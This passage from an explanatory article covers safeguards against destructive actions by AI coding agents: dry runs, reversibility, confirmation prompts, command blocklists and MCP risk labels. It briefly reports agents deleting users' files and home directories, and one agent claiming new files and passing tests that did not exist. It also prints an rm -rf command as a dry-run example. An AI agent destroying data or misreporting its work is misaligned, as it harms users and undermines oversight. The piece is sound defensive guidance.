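Reading the state back is cheap when the dangerous step comes second. After mkdir, an agent can check the exit code and list the parent folder, then move one file and confirm that it arrived before moving the rest. A developer can also make the second command depend on the first. If an agent writes

`mkdir "..\new" && move * "..\new\"`

then Windows runs the move only if mkdir succeeded.

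A check should use the actual state of the computer rather than the agent's description of it. *Antigravity bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes another Google coding agent that announced new files and passing tests. The user then inspected the disk six times and found none of the claimed changes.

For a deletion, the check has to come first. Some commands offer a dry run, which shows what would happen without doing it. PowerShell's version of move has an option called -WhatIf for this, while the Command Prompt's version has none. On a Mac, someone could put the word "echo" in front of the command that deleted the home directory:

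`echo rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

For a user called Anna, this would print a line ending in "/Users/anna/" without deleting anything. The full path replaces the "~" and is harder to mistake for a folder in the project.

A dry run is a very accurate world model because the real system produces the prediction. But something still has to judge the output. In the study of agents with a perfect simulator, most models did no better with the simulator than without it. Making dry runs available may therefore not be enough unless the program requires one before a deletion and shows the result to someone who can stop it.

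### Undoing a command or asking first

Making actions reversible helps even when nobody foresees the effect. An agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. When it reorganises a folder, it can copy the files and check the copies against the originals before removing the originals. Commenting on Gupta's loss, Willison argued that a central skill in using coding agents is running them where their mistakes won't matter, such as in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer.

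Another reader replied that this wouldn't have saved Gupta's files, because they were inside the folder that Gemini was supposed to work on. A container protects everything outside it, but the project inside needs a backup somewhere else. Committing to Git before each request helps, but an agent can delete Git's records as easily as any other folder, so one developer regularly sends a copy to another machine. A commenter in *Another AI fail* pointed out that Gemini CLI had a sandbox and a way to revert changes, but users had to turn on the revert option.

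Asking for confirmation lets a person stop a command they recognize as dangerous. Gemini CLI's *Execute shell commands* shows a prompt that asks the user to allow each command before it runs. This works best when the danger is visible in the command. A careful reader who knows Macs might have noticed the "~/" at the end of a list of folders. Gupta, who isn't a developer, would have had to spot a danger in a request to create a folder and move files into it.

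Users can also turn off the prompts that ask for their approval. Claude Code has a setting for this, which a commenter mentions in *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a Hacker News thread that tamnd started. There's no evidence that the user who lost the home directory had turned the setting on.

Blocking dangerous commands by name has a related weakness. Google's later documentation for Gemini CLI explains how to block every command that starts with `rm`, but warns that users can't rely on this for security because the program only matches text. Such a list would have stopped the December deletion, but not the move command or `git reset`, whose names don't suggest deletion. Adding those commands to the list would also block a lot of harmless work.

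### Labels for destructive tools

Developers can instead describe the risk in the tool that an agent uses. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has included labels for this since March 2025. The program that runs the agent can use them to decide, for example, when to ask the user. As the protocol's 2025 specification defines them, they are:

| Label | Meaning if true | Value if the developer leaves it out |
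| --- | --- | --- |
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with things outside a closed system, such as the web | true |

The cautious values in the last column mean a program should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. The labels are still only hints. A careless or dishonest developer could mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so under the specification, programs should not rely on labels from untrusted sources.

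A label also applies to a whole tool, even if the tool can do very different things. Gemini CLI's shell tool can list a folder or wipe a disk, so an honest developer has to label it destructive. If the program asks for confirmation every time, the user will approve hundreds of harmless listings and may stop reading the prompts.

Narrower tools make the labels more useful. A developer could provide separate tools for listing, deleting and moving files. The move tool could return an error without moving anything if the destination folder is missing or already contains a file of the same name. It would check the folder on every call, even if the model's output indicated that the folder had just been created.
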